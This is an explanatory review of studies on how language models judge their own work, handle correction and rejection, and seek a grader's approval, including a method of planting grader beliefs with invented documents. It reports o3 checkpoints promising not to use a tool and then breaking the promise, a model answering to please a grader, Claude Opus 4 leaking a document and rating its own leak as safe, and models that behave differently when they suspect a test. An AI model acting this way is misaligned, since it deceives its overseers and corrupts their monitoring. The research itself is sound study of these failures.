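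These scores fell because the bias raised GPT-5's ratings more for failing patches than for passing ones. No cutoff could then separate the two groups as well as before. If every rating had risen by two points, the patches would have stayed in the same order, and a developer could have compensated by raising the score needed for approval.

The bias could also change decisions. In another experiment, the researchers hid unsafe instructions in code comments and kept the patches in which the model had complied. In one setting, the bias made a model five times as likely to approve such a patch. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes leaked a confidential document by email. It occasionally rated the leak 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. The opposite pattern was five to ten times rarer. Letting a model reason more before it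 answered didn't consistently reduce the bias.

The researchers also had models rate each other's patches in the same settings, to check whether the follow-up question might lead to kinder ratings than the baseline prompt regardless of who wrote the patch. Across pairs of models, the bias was concentrated where the judge had also written the patch. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches, AUROC stayed at 0.99 even when the patches appeared in Sonnet's own turn. In a separate test with essays that the models hadn't written, seven of the ten models rated the essays more harshly when they were presented as the model's own.

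The bias in the code experiments therefore depended on both the patch appearing in the model's turn and the model having written it. Khullar and colleagues infer that models somehow recognize their own answers. Familiarity alone can't explain the result, because the patch is equally familiar in both turns, but it may be how a model detects that an earlier reply is its own. On a set of computer tasks with ready-made actions, however, ratings sometimes shifted even though the rating model hadn't chosen the actions.

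The models in these experiments took only a few simple steps before rating their work. The researchers did not test long projects, where an agent might rate work it did hours earlier.

### Telling a model that it is the author

If a model favors work it believes is its own, telling it that it wrote a patch should have a similar effect to putting the patch in the assistant's turn. Khullar and colleagues tested this with insecure patches in the user's turn. They told the model that it had written the patch, told it that another model had, or didn't mention an author. The average ratings typically differed by no more than half a point on a ten-point scale, much less than the difference made by moving the patch into the assistant's turn.

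Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, found that labels do affect models' judgments. To prevent any model from being recognized by its prose, they had ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, each choose 20 story ingredients from a list of 200. Each ingredient was a ready-made sentence about an event, a character, a setting or a style. The models then rated each other's selections and their own for qualities such as originality and coherence.

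Without labels, seven of the ten models gave their own selections higher average scores than the others'. But the selections rated highest by the models that made them often scored well with the other judges too. Chae and colleagues adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, and left out two judges that gave almost everything similar scores. The remaining self-preference was 0.003 points on a seven-point scale.

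The researchers then labeled each selection either as the judge's own or as another language model's. The same selection scored 0.43 points higher when labeled as the judge's own than when labeled as another model's, whether or not the label was true. For six judges, the "own" label raised scores and the "other" label lowered them, compared with no label. Claude Opus 4.7 showed only the first effect, and GPT-5.5 only the second. In a follow-up with research proposals, the "own" label raised overall scores by 0.2 points on a ten-point scale but slightly lowered feasibility scores.

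The two studies conflict less than they seem to. A shift of 0.43 on a scale from 1 to 7 equals about 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 10, only a little more than the half-point differences that Khullar and colleagues considered small. Much of the remaining difference may come from the tasks. The originality of story ingredients is a matter of taste, so a label can sway that score more than it can sway the score of a patch with a visible security flaw.

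In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) made the much bolder claim that "self-love" is deeply encoded in these models. They gave chatbots pleasant and unpleasant words and asked them to put one of two model names after each word. GPT-4o matched its own name with the pleasant words and its rival's with the unpleasant ones in 90% of cases when the rival was Claude and 98% when it was Gemini.

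The preference disappeared when the researchers used the API, which lets programs send requests to a model directly. GPT-4o then chose at about the rate expected by chance. The public chatbot apparently begins with hidden instructions telling the model it is ChatGPT, which the API lacks. Telling the model its name restored the preference. Telling GPT-4o that it was Gemini made it favor Gemini's name almost every time, and the same method worked with an invented model called Kingo.

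This is good evidence that an assigned identity can affect a model's word choices, and Lehr and colleagues found related effects when models assessed job candidates and software proposals. But their experiments concern names, companies and identities, and don't test whether a model judges its own answers leniently. One sentence can also transfer the preference to a rival, which fits poorly with the idea of self-love. The model may only have learned from human writing that speakers usually associate themselves with good things.

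### Ownership bias

Models also express more confidence in an answer when it appears in their own turn than in the user's. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this "ownership bias". They gave six post-trained open models a multiple-choice question with one of its four options already filled in as the answer, in either the assistant's turn or the user's, and asked how likely that answer was to be correct. They repeated this for all four options.

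They measured confidence in three ways: the probability the model assigned to the word "true", a percentage it stated, and a phrase such as "somewhat high". The table gives, in percentage points, the average rise in confidence when the answer moved from the user's turn to the assistant's, and the average calibration error in each case.

| Measure of confidence | Rise in confidence | Error, assistant's turn | Error, user's turn | Error, base models |
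|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "true" | 15.8 | 28.8 | 19.0 | 9.6 |
| Stated percentage | 18.1 | 60.8 | 42.9 | 39.3 |
| Phrase | 26.8 | 50.1 | 24.0 | 34.0 |

The effect varied widely between models. Moving the answer raised the stated percentage by 35 points for the larger Qwen3 model but by only 1.5 points for the larger Llama model. The average rises were smaller on questions about common misconceptions, between 8 and 11 points. On mathematics problems, the stated percentage and the phrase also rose less, but the probability of "true" rose more, by 19.5 points. For GPT-5.2, the rises on the original test were 8 to 22 points. The first measure gives the fairest estimate, because with the other two the question's wording also changed from "the answer" to "your answer".

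Sycophancy would have produced the opposite result, because a model that defers to users should be more confident in their answers than in its own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that the models instead trust their own process for choosing answers. A model that gave an answer presumably found it more likely than the alternatives.

That inference would often be reasonable. Only 25% of the options in the test were correct, but when these models chose freely, they were right 58% to 83% of the time. An answer that a model actually chose therefore deserves more confidence than a random option. The inference failed here because the researchers had put every option, right or wrong, in the assistant's turn. At least some of the bias could come from this inference rather than from favoritism.

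This may also help explain why placement alone was enough here but had little effect on another model's patch in the code experiments. Unlike a patch, which may contain signs of who wrote it, the letter "B" contains nothing to contradict the impression that the model chose it.

The researchers' remedy is to present a model's answer as the user's before asking the model how confident it is. This requires no retraining and, as the table shows, reduces calibration error by 10 to 26 points. For phrases, it brings the error below the base models' level. But because the models were badly overconfident, almost anything that lowered their confidence would have reduced the error. The researchers generally saw no clear separation between the models' confidence in right and wrong answers, so the remedy may do less to identify which answers are wrong.

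### Accepting corrections

A model with a stake in its own work might resist corrections to it. Guey and Bougault (2026) tested this in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, using writing tasks with simple rules, such as including a certain word or using no commas. When a draft broke a rule, they looked for a small edit that a program could verify fixed the problem without breaking any other rule. The model that had written the draft then accepted or rejected the edit within the original conversation. A different model also decided whether to accept the edit, but in a new conversation where the text appeared only as a "draft response". Neither model was told that a program had verified the edit.

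Across 85 drafts, models rejected 15.3% of the verified fixes to their own drafts, while fresh models rejected 20.4%. The gap was −5.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval −12.9 to +2.7), where a positive gap would mean that models resisted corrections to their own drafts more than fresh models did. The interval includes zero, so the experiment did not detect an effect in either direction.

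Each fresh model came from a different family than the author and had its own standards, which weakens the comparison. Authors' rejection rates were between 14% and 18% in all four families, but the rates for the fresh models judging their drafts ranged from 9% to 44%. The fresh models that judged Llama's drafts happened to be strict, which made Llama look unusually open to correction. Strict fresh models could also hide some defensiveness in the overall result. Guey and Bougault estimate that they could have missed an effect of up to about 13 points.

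They also used only mid-tier models, such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, because stronger ones break too few of these rules. The rules were simple too, and it is harder for a model to deny that a text contains a comma than to defend an argument or a style.

Authors gave 39 reasons for rejecting fixes. Another model classified 38 of them as pointing out a flaw and one as a preference for the original. One author objected, for example, that the edit spoiled a limerick's rhyme scheme, which the program didn't check. These explanations show that a verified fix can still make a text worse, but they don't establish why the models rejected the edits.

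The result is compatible with the finding that models overrate their own failing patches. A model rating a patch has to find the fault itself, while a model offered a fix can see what someone thinks is wrong. Self-attribution bias might make a model less likely to notice its mistakes without making it reluctant to correct them.

### Does approval training cause any of this?

Approval training could plausibly make models lenient toward their own answers, since graders may prefer an assistant that stands by its work. The experiments above can't confirm this, because Khullar and colleagues tested only post-trained models, as did Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues when they moved answers between turns. The base models in Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' table answered a plain prompt with no assistant turn, so their results can't show whether base models have an ownership bias.

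One study compares a base model with its chat version, but it tests whether they recognize their own writing, not whether they favor it. Ackerman and Panickssery (2024), in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, showed both versions of a small Llama model one text at a time and asked whether the model had written it. Across four sets of its own and human-written texts, the chat version was right 52% to 66% of the time. The base version was right 48% to 50% of the time, no better than chance. The researchers think the chat version learned during post-training what its own output looks like. But when texts were cut to equal length, it mostly failed to tell its own from those of other chat models, so it may have recognized a style that many assistants share.

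If self-attribution bias requires a model to recognize its own work, post-training may help make the bias possible. But this comparison doesn't separate the effects of imitation from those of reward.

In *Beyond the Surface* (2025), researchers trained a Llama model and a Qwen model to imitate the same example conversations. Both showed less self-preference than the versions released by their developers, perhaps because they now wrote more alike. Some self-preference remained, which the paper suggests may come from the models' earlier training on ordinary text.

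*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) offers stronger evidence about imitation. Tsui placed the same error in either the user's turn or the assistant's and measured how often 14 open models still reached the right answer. In one example, a model corrected a user who wrote that 1 + 1 is 3, but ended its turn without comment when the same statement appeared as its own. The "blind spot" is the relative drop in the success rate when the error moves from the user's turn to the assistant's. If a model recovers from 80% of errors in the user's turn but only 28% in its own, its blind spot is $1 - 0.28/0.80$, or 65%. The average blind spot was 64.5%.

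Tsui traced this to the example conversations used in post-training, which rarely show anyone making and then correcting a mistake. Training a Llama model on 5,306 examples rich in corrections reduced its blind spot by 76%, without any reward. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89% without any training, so the models already had the knowledge they needed. However, the test measures whether a model stops to correct itself, not how it rates its work when asked. Models trained to reason at length had little or no blind spot, but extra reasoning did not reliably remove self-attribution bias in the code experiments.

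Approval training might still contribute in two ways. First, Tsui suggests that people who write or grade answers prefer polished text without visible mistakes and corrections, which would teach models not to revisit what they have written. Second, developers usually build a reward model by further training an existing language model, and *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that reward models slightly favor text written by the model they were built from. If an assistant and its reward model share a starting point, training could reward the assistant for sounding like itself. That could strengthen a preference for familiar text, but it wouldn't explain why the same patch gets a better rating in a different turn. No one has tested either idea by changing the reward and measuring how the resulting model judges its own answers.

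Researchers could run such a test on the open models used to trace sycophancy, which have copies saved at each stage of training. They could place the same answer in the user's turn and then the assistant's turn, and see at which stage the bias appears. Base models have no user and assistant turns, but a transcript with two named speakers would be a rough substitute. A stronger test would train two copies of one model, rewarding one for defending its earlier answers and the other for finding fault with them. If only the first became lenient toward its own answers, that would show that reward can produce the bias, though not that ordinary approval training does.

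## What do models do when their answer is challenged or rejected?

Users complain that language models sometimes keep defending an answer after someone has pointed out the mistake, and sometimes abandon a correct answer as soon as anyone doubts it. Wanting to protect its record would explain the first behavior, and wanting immediate approval would explain the second, but neither motive alone would explain a model that does both.

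### Hiding the first answer

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) studied both tendencies in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, using a method that wouldn't work on people. Researchers can edit the transcript to hide a model's earlier answer, which leaves the model with no memory of what it chose.

Most of the tests used Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google. Gemma first chose between two latitudes for a city, such as 16.8 and 25.3 for Ban Pa Sak in Thailand. The researchers measured its confidence using the probabilities it gave the two options. A second prompt then either showed Gemma its first answer or replaced the answer with "xx". The prompt also included advice from another language model, with a stated accuracy of 50% to 100%. The advice agreed with Gemma's answer, disagreed with it, or was blanked out. Gemma then made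 a final choice. The researchers had invented the adviser, so they could pair any advice with any accuracy, and they ran 2,000 questions through all 36 combinations of conditions.

They compared Gemma's final confidence with ideal Bayesian updating, the rule in probability theory for how far new evidence should shift a belief. If $p$ is Gemma's confidence in its first answer and $a$ is the accuracy of an adviser who disagrees, its new confidence should be

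$$\frac{p(1-a)}{p(1-a) + (1-p)a}$$

If Gemma is 80% confident in its answer and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees, its confidence should fall to 63%. It should switch answers only if the adviser's accuracy is higher than Gemma's initial confidence.

The table shows how often Gemma changed its answer and how many percentage points its final confidence in its first answer was above or below the ideal level.

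| Advice | Changed, answer hidden | Changed, answer visible | Confidence error, hidden | Confidence error, visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | about 12% | 0% | +0.1 | +21.0 |
| Agrees | near 0% | 0% | +5.1 | +9.0 |
| Disagrees | 85.0% | 39.2% | −30.0 | +8.6 |

Across all kinds of advice, Gemma changed its answer 32.5% of the time when that answer was hidden and 13.1% of the time when it was visible. With no advice, seeing its answer gave Gemma no new information but left it 21 points too confident, and it never changed its answer.

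Gemma also overreacted to disagreement. When its answer was hidden, opposing advice changed its confidence 2.58 times as much as it should have, on average, while agreeing advice had close to the right effect (1.095 times). In the example above, a drop 2.58 times as large as it should be would take Gemma from 80% to about 37%, so it would switch answers when it should have stayed. The difference suggests that Gemma wasn't merely copying whichever answer appeared in the prompt, since agreeing advice should then have had too much influence as well.

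When the answer was visible and the adviser disagreed, the two errors partly cancelled out. After subtracting the boost from the visible answer, the researchers found that opposing advice still had twice the influence it should have had.

In a larger run with hidden answers, Gemma was more likely than not to switch if its confidence was below 77% and its adviser was 50% accurate, even though such an adviser is no better than a coin toss and should change nobody's mind. With a 70% accurate adviser, the threshold was 96% when it should have been 70%.

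### What holds a model to its answer

When Gemma kept an answer it could see, it was reconsidering the question rather than just copying the answer. To test this, the researchers asked it which of two numbers was even, which it always got right, and sometimes replaced its answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed 74.5% of these planted answers but only 8.8% of its own.

In another test, the prompt attributed the first answer to a different model of similar size. The effect of seeing the answer disappeared. Gemma changed the answer 33.2% of the time when it was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden. This is an odd way to weigh evidence, because another model's answer would give Gemma new information, while its own earlier answer doesn't.

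Gemma's tendency to keep an answer it can see looks like attachment to its own work. Kumaran and colleagues attribute it to a drive for self-consistency, and suggest that the visible answer stands in for the evidence that produced it. Gemma's confidence already reflects that evidence, so it may be counting the evidence twice. If Gemma were simply protecting its record, it should also have resisted opposing advice, but it gave such advice too much weight even when it could see its own answer.

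Approval-seeking doesn't explain this well either, since the adviser was neither the user nor a grader. The researchers think RLHF may have made models too deferential to anyone who disagrees with them, and they propose running the same test on models trained without it. For now, the best evidence on the cause is Yao and colleagues' finding that open models learned mostly in post-training to give way to objections.

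GPT-4o showed both of Gemma's biases. OpenAI's o1-preview also stuck to answers it could see, but the researchers couldn't read its probabilities and so couldn't compare its confidence with the ideal. Kumaran and colleagues later published the study in *Nature Machine Intelligence*.

A model's stated confidence also seems to depend on whether it will stand by its answer. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), models answered a question and rated their confidence before learning that they could either send the answer to a user or replace it with "I don't know". Across eight tests (four models, including GPT-4o and Gemma 4, on two question sets each), confidence on a scale of verbal labels predicted this decision better than it predicted whether the answer was right, by a median of 0.13 AUROC. The median difference was only 0.018 for confidence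 calculated from the models' probabilities.

This could happen even if stated confidence were only a rough estimate of correctness, as long as the models used the same estimate to decide what to send. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that the probabilities could explain. What remained still predicted which answers the models would send, but was little better than chance at predicting which were right. So "I'm 90% sure" may mean something closer to "I'll stand by this" than "this is 90% likely to be true". The models gave their ratings before any user was mentioned, so they had no obvious reason to inflate them to win a user over.

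### When the user objects

In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) tested whether an argument has more influence when it comes from a user. They gave eight models multiple-choice questions and paired each model's answer with a conflicting answer from another model. The model's original answer was right in about half of the pairs. In one version, the other model's reasoning appeared as the user's reply. In another, the model saw both answers in a single message and judged which was more accurate. The researchers also tried shorter objections from the user. The table shows the average rate at which the models adopted the other answer.

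| How the other answer appeared | Overall | First answer right | First answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both answers side by side | 43.6% | 31.1% | 55.7% |
| User gives full reasoning | 56.1% | 45.2% | 66.4% |
| User formally asks the model to assess a bare answer | 24.1% | 16.4% | 31.7% |
| "Are you sure? I think the answer is C." | 53.8% | 42.5% | 64.5% |
| "The answer should be C." | 84.5% | 75.7% | 92.9% |

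Every model except GPT-4o mini found the same reasoning more persuasive as a user's objection than in a side-by-side comparison, though the difference was small for some. Llama 3.3 70B was persuaded 86% of the time in conversation and 57% side by side, while GPT-4o mini was persuaded 38% of the time in conversation and 46% side by side. Models tend to rate their own work more favorably when it appears in their own turn, which should have made them harder to persuade in conversation, but for most of these models the user's objection evidently had a stronger effect.

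With every kind of objection, the models were less likely to give up a right answer than a wrong one, so they didn't ignore the evidence. But the flat statement "The answer should be C" persuaded them more often than a full argument, and made them abandon three-quarters of their right answers. Kim and Khashabi attribute this to its casual, assertive tone. However, only the formal objections included an instruction to take the earlier analysis into account. A model could also reasonably read "The answer should be C" as coming from someone who has seen the answer key.

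### Corrections that models fail to use

If models give in so easily, repeated correct feedback should fix almost any mistake. *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with five models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When a model got a problem wrong, GPT-4.1 mini, which had the correct answer, explained the mistake without revealing the solution. The first model then tried again, up to ten times.

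The feedback helped, mostly in the first two to four attempts, but the models then leveled off below the accuracy they could have reached by using all of it. On AIME, a mathematics competition for high-school students, even the best model stayed 15 to 25 percentage points short. The researchers ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended reasoning, and used another model, o4-mini, to classify the problems it still hadn't solved. Across four sets of questions, o4-mini attributed 63% to 100% of these to "feedback resistance", meaning that the feedback was clear and accurate but the model failed to incorporate it. On a sample of cases, two human annotators agreed with o4-mini's classifications 96% of the time.

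"Resistance" covers both models that refuse to back down and models that accept a correction but then fail to carry it out. Inability probably explains many of the failures. Both versions of Claude became nearly perfect at multiplying five-digit numbers, but no model got above 20% when the researchers switched the arithmetic to base 16. Inability is a harder explanation to accept for multiple-choice tests, where models often kept returning to one or two options that had already been rejected, even though they could have picked another letter.

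It is still unknown why the models didn't make full use of the feedback. Jiang and colleagues found no significant link between a model's initial confidence and how much it improved, although overconfidence would be the natural explanation if the models were defending their answers. Models were also no more resistant to correction on familiar topics, and different models got stuck on different questions. Generating 25 new answers at a time and discarding those already tried raised accuracy, but not to the level that perfect use of the feedback would have reached.

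### How one model can do all of this

Llama 3.3 70B was tested in both of the last two studies. It switched 98% of the time when a user wrote "The answer should be" followed by another option, but its performance leveled off when it received accurate explanations of its mistakes. One difference is that the first test gave Llama a new answer to adopt, while the second required it to work one out. If it reasons much as it did before, it may repeat the mistake, even if it would accept the right answer from someone else. This would also fit Guey and Bougault's finding that models accepted most verified fixes to their own drafts, since those fixes were supplied to them.

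Gemma's results show how a model can both cling to its answer and give in to disagreement. Seeing its own answer made Gemma more confident, and disagreement made it less confident, in both cases by more than the evidence justified. Its final choice depended on which effect was stronger. When its answer was visible, it never switched if nobody disagreed, but it switched 39% of the time if the adviser did. A user's blunt objection apparently sways most models more strongly, though nobody has tested all these situations on a single model with the same questions.

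A preference for its own answers could explain why a model sticks to them when challenged, and a preference for approval could explain some of the cases where it gives in. But a model could also have learned each response separately, without having either preference. Failing to use good feedback serves neither preference, because a model that keeps submitting wrong answers doesn't protect its record or win approval.

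### Gemma under repeated rejection

A model can often resolve a single objection by agreeing with the user. In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) removed that option by having a scripted user reject whatever the model said. They tested nine models from seven families, including Gemma, Gemini, Claude and GPT. Some tasks were number puzzles with no solution, so the rejections were fair. Others were ordinary requests or questions such as "What is the capital of France?" The user rejected two to seven replies in a row, usually with a neutral remark such as "No, that's not right. Try again."

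Claude Sonnet 4 scored each reply for frustration from 0 to 10, and the researchers counted 5 or more as high. Gemma 3 27B showed high frustration in 35% of its responses, compared with less than 1% for every model outside the Gemma and Gemini families. In eight-turn conversations, the figure for Gemma rose above 70%.

In a response that scored 6, Gemma wrote, "I am clearly failing spectacularly at this problem." Some of its replies at the top of the scale broke down into capital letters and long rows of emojis. Gemini models also criticized themselves harshly, but stayed coherent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 instead told a user that continuing to call its answer incorrect "won't produce a different result".

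The researchers' blog post, also called *Gemma Needs Help*, reports that Gemma's frustration fell almost to zero when the user said "Ok" instead of rejecting each answer, even on impossible puzzles that it knew it hadn't solved. Hiding its earlier replies also reduced frustration substantially.

A reader commenting on the post concluded that social feedback drives the spiral, rather than failure itself. This is plausible, but "Ok" also removes the demand for another attempt, so the experiment doesn't separate disapproval from the pressure to keep trying. The effect of hiding earlier replies suggests that part of the escalation comes from Gemma continuing its own increasingly upset text.

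Even if rejection triggers the outbursts, they are a poor way to get an answer accepted. An incoherent reply is less likely to satisfy the user than another calm attempt, and Gemini Flash sometimes refused to continue. A model can therefore be sensitive to rejection without acting in ways that help it avoid rejection.

### What training did to Gemma

To find out where the behavior came from, Soligo and colleagues compared base and post-trained versions of Gemma, Qwen and OLMo. Base models don't hold conversations reliably, so the researchers gave every model the same partly written replies to continue. They took these replies from conversations in which Gemma expressed frustration, and paraphrased them to remove Gemma's style.

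The base versions of Gemma, Qwen and OLMo expressed broadly similar levels of frustration. Post-training raised the level in Gemma and lowered it in the other two. Given the start of a reply to a number puzzle, cut off before any emotional language, the base version of Gemma expressed high frustration in 2% of its continuations and the post-trained version in 6%. The post-trained versions of Qwen and OLMo did so in none.

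Another commenter suggested that Gemma had been trained so hard to please that it becomes distressed when it can't. Nobody has tested this, and Google hasn't published enough about Gemma's post-training for outsiders to identify the stage responsible. Eagerness to please can't be the whole explanation. The Llama models are among the quickest to give in to users, yet in a separate set of open-ended conversations, a 70-billion-weight Llama showed much less distress than Gemma. A third suggestion was that Gemma reverts to the style of its base model under stress, which fits poorly with the finding that the base model was less prone to frustration.

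The researchers then tried to train the behavior away. Training Gemma to imitate 650 calm conversations didn't work, but preference training on 280 pairs of replies to number puzzles did. In each pair, the calm reply was marked as preferred and the frustrated one as rejected. After one pass through these pairs, high-frustration responses fell from 35% to 0.3% across all the tests, including those with no puzzles. Gemma's scores on mathematics, science and reasoning tests didn't fall.

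Retraining was better at preventing spirals of distress than at stopping them once they had started. When the retrained model had to continue a reply that was already extremely distressed, 38% of its continuations still showed high frustration.

Gemma 4, Google's next generation of the model, shows less frustration even without this fix. Dhoot and Shah (2026), in *Failing to Ragebait the New Gemma*, put it through the same kind of repeated rejection. Its frustration rose during the conversation and was slightly worse than in some other models, but stayed far below Gemma 3's. When they rewrote its first six replies to sound frustrated, Gemma 4 quickly calmed down, whereas Gemma 3 continued in the same tone.

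Gemma 4 also writes out its reasoning before it replies, and this reasoning stayed analytical while the replies became more frustrated. In Claude Sonnet 4.6, frustration rose in both the reasoning and the replies. The error bars were wide, so this difference between the models may not be real. Dhoot and Shah don't know what Google changed, and they note that training could have taught the model only to stop putting frustration into words.

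### Is it distress?

The blog post *Model Drama*, which its author drafted with help from Claude, argues that the frustration scale doesn't distinguish distress from firm disagreement. When the scripted user kept asking about a "De Monsa rule" that the models couldn't identify, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 4 for refusing to make something up, and Grok 4.1 scored 6 for suggesting that the user was trying to manipulate it. Gemma's replies with similar scores mostly accepted the blame. On this reading, *Gemma Needs Help* found a narrow, fixable fault and presented it as an emotional problem.

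The objection that the scale may mistake firmness for distress is a good one, but it doesn't undermine the main comparison, because that mistake would exaggerate the frustration of the firmer models, which already scored very low. The objection to the language of emotion is stronger, although Soligo and colleagues themselves say that their tests can't distinguish between internal states, role-play and patterns learned from human writing about frustration.

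Looking inside the model helps only a little. The researchers found weaker signs of negative emotion in the retrained Gemma's internal activity, even while it processed highly frustrated text, so the training seems to have done more than suppress the words. But such activity needn't involve any feeling. Anthropic's *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 also has internal representations of emotion concepts. Anthropic says a model needs something like this to predict human writing, because an angry customer writes differently from a satisfied one. According to The Transmitter, the company cautions that this doesn't mean Claude experiences emotions as a person does.

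Distress-like text is weak evidence that rejection is bad for a model, because training strongly affects whether a model produces such text. Three similar base models reacted to rejection very differently after their developers' post-training, and training on a few hundred examples almost eliminated the reaction in one of them. Calm text can also be a product of training, so it is weak evidence that nothing is wrong. *Gemma Gets Help*, a follow-up that reduces Gemma's frustration by a different training method, leaves open whether models have experiences that matter morally, but calls such training "cheap insurance" in case they do.

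## Does a model's behaviour follow what it believes its grader wants?

When a model changes its answer after a user objects, it may be trying to please the user, but the objection also gives it new text to respond to. A cleaner experiment would keep the task the same and change only what the model believes will win approval. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) does this for beliefs about graders. It is the most direct measurement of approval-tracking so far, and was a joint project of OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for deceptive behavior.

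They measure reward-seeking, meaning behaviour that tracks a grader's approval. The grader could be a reward model in training, a scoring program in a test or a monitor after release. They don't try to tell whether a model wants approval for its own sake or as a means to something else.

### Why not just ask?

Some models write about their graders without being asked to. In one test, a user asked a version of OpenAI's o3 for a random odd number, but the prompt also contained a stray-looking block of data describing a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should satisfy the grader and answered 4.

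Written reasoning about a grader is evidence of reward-seeking but a poor measure of it. A model can act on a belief about its grader without writing it down. On tests designed to tempt two versions of o3, the models wrote about a grader in 30–32% of responses but acted to satisfy one in 39–42%. Other responses contain so much speculation about grading that nobody can tell which thought led to the answer.

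An easier alternative is to state the grader's preference in the prompt, reverse it in a second prompt and compare the results. Højmark and colleagues tried this by telling models that graders preferred one coding style and that users or OpenAI's leaders preferred another. The method worked when they also told the model whom to please. Without that instruction, the results depended on details that shouldn't have mattered. When the preferences appeared in the user's message, GPT-5.5 leaned toward the grader's style by 19 and 40 percentage points in two comparisons. After the researchers added one line naming the task "subtle_bug", the figures became −9 and −5.

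The likely reason is that models recognize the conflict as a test. GPT-5.5 wrote at one point, "maybe this is trap to see if model chooses grading over OpenAI?" A model that suspects a test may side with the user because it expects the testers to reward that choice, so a reward-seeking model could appear not to be seeking reward. Asking a model which party it tries to please has the same weakness.

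### Teaching a belief with invented documents

Højmark and colleagues therefore put the belief into the model's weights through synthetic document finetuning. They first described a fictional world in which the belief was true. A language model split the description into separate facts and expanded them into about 4,600 documents, including news articles, internal memos and academic papers. The researchers then trained the model under study on these documents, using the same next-word prediction that produces a base model. They could then leave the grader's preferences out of the later test's prompt, so there was no stated conflict to arouse suspicion.

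The beliefs concerned three style choices in the programming language Python, none of which has a right answer. The first was whether to build a list in one line, with a list comprehension, or in several lines, with a loop that adds items one at a time. The others were between single and double quotation marks, and between code that handles errors gracefully and code that stops at the first error. One invented document, the script of a programming video, claims that solutions with list comprehensions pass 96% of the graders' quality checks.

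None of the documents show an AI system following the grader's preference, because a model trained on such examples could learn to imitate them without caring what the grader wanted.

The models did learn what the grader preferred. When asked directly, every version of o3 in the study named the preferred style almost without error. The researchers also scanned about 80,000 responses from all their models for signs that a model thought the information about the grader might be fake, and found one case. The scan could only detect doubts that the models wrote down. The researchers also aren't sure that the method will keep working on more capable models, which may notice that someone has altered their beliefs.

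### Two copies with opposite beliefs

Suppose a model learns that graders reward list comprehensions and starts writing more of them. It may be doing so to get the grader's approval. But it may also think of comprehensions more often because it has read thousands of documents about them, or it may have inferred that users like them too and write them for the user's sake.

Højmark and colleagues saw this last kind of inference in their early experiments. They trained one model to please OpenAI's leaders, then gave it documents about an invented European regulation that required comprehensions. The model reasoned that the leaders would want to comply, so it wrote comprehensions.

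The final design prevents this by giving the grader and users opposite preferences. One copy of the model learns that the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops. A second copy learns the opposite. Neither style can please both parties, so a general wish to please everyone gives the model no reason to favour the grader's choice. Both copies also read about both styles, so any effect of merely mentioning comprehensions should appear in both.

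Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account for OpenAI's research blog, define the grader gap as

$$\text{Grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

Here $f$ is a feature such as list comprehensions and $\neg f$ is its opposite. $G$ is the grader and $D$ is the other party, either the user or the developer. The first term is the rate at which the feature appears in the work of the copy that believes the grader wants it and the other party doesn't. The second term is the same rate for the copy with the opposite beliefs.

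In an invented example, the first copy uses comprehensions 80% of the time and the second 25%, so the grader gap is 55 percentage points. A model that wrote comprehensions only out of habit would use them equally often in both copies and have a gap of zero. A model that followed users instead, with the two rates swapped, would have a gap of −55. Because the gap measures the grader's influence relative to users' influence, a model influenced equally by both would also score zero.

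For many of their results, the researchers convert each rate $R$ to its log-odds, $\log\frac{R}{1-R}$, before subtracting. This helps when a style is already very common or very rare. An eight-point rise from 90% to 98% takes the odds from 9 to 1 up to 49 to 1, while an eight-point rise from 46% to 54% hardly changes them. In the invented example, the gap in log-odds is about 2.5.

### The gap grew during o3's training

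The researchers applied the method to four checkpoints, which are versions of the model saved at successive stages of a training run for o3. The run used reinforcement learning to improve the model's capabilities, and the checkpoints had received no safety training. The parties were the grader, OpenAI's leaders, the worldwide community of people who code with language models, and European law, which served as a control because a model has little reason to care about it. The preferences that the documents gave all four parties were fictional. The researchers trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three style choices, six pairs of parties and two directions.

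They then tested the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks. In ten, the code was part of a dilemma, such as whether to falsify a compliance report, but only the style of the code counted.

On average, the gap in the grader's favor grew between the early and late checkpoints, whichever party opposed the grader. The gaps between the other parties stayed small and changed comparatively little. They should have grown too if training had simply made o3 more responsive to anyone whose preferences it had read about.

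The increase was clear on short Python problems, but on a standard set of programming exercises the researchers estimated only a 60% to 81% probability of any increase, depending on the opposing party. On a set of ethical dilemmas, the gap between the grader and the user probably shrank. In the ten sets added later, the probability of an increase was above 95% in 20 of the 30 comparisons.

Højmark and colleagues also tested whether honesty depended on the grader. In new documents, one party rewarded finishing the task no matter what and the other rewarded honesty. The model then had to complete a coding task that required a certain tool, but a supervisor would give it the access it needed only if it promised never to use that tool. The table shows how often it made the promise and broke it.

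| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leaders want honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leaders want finishing | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

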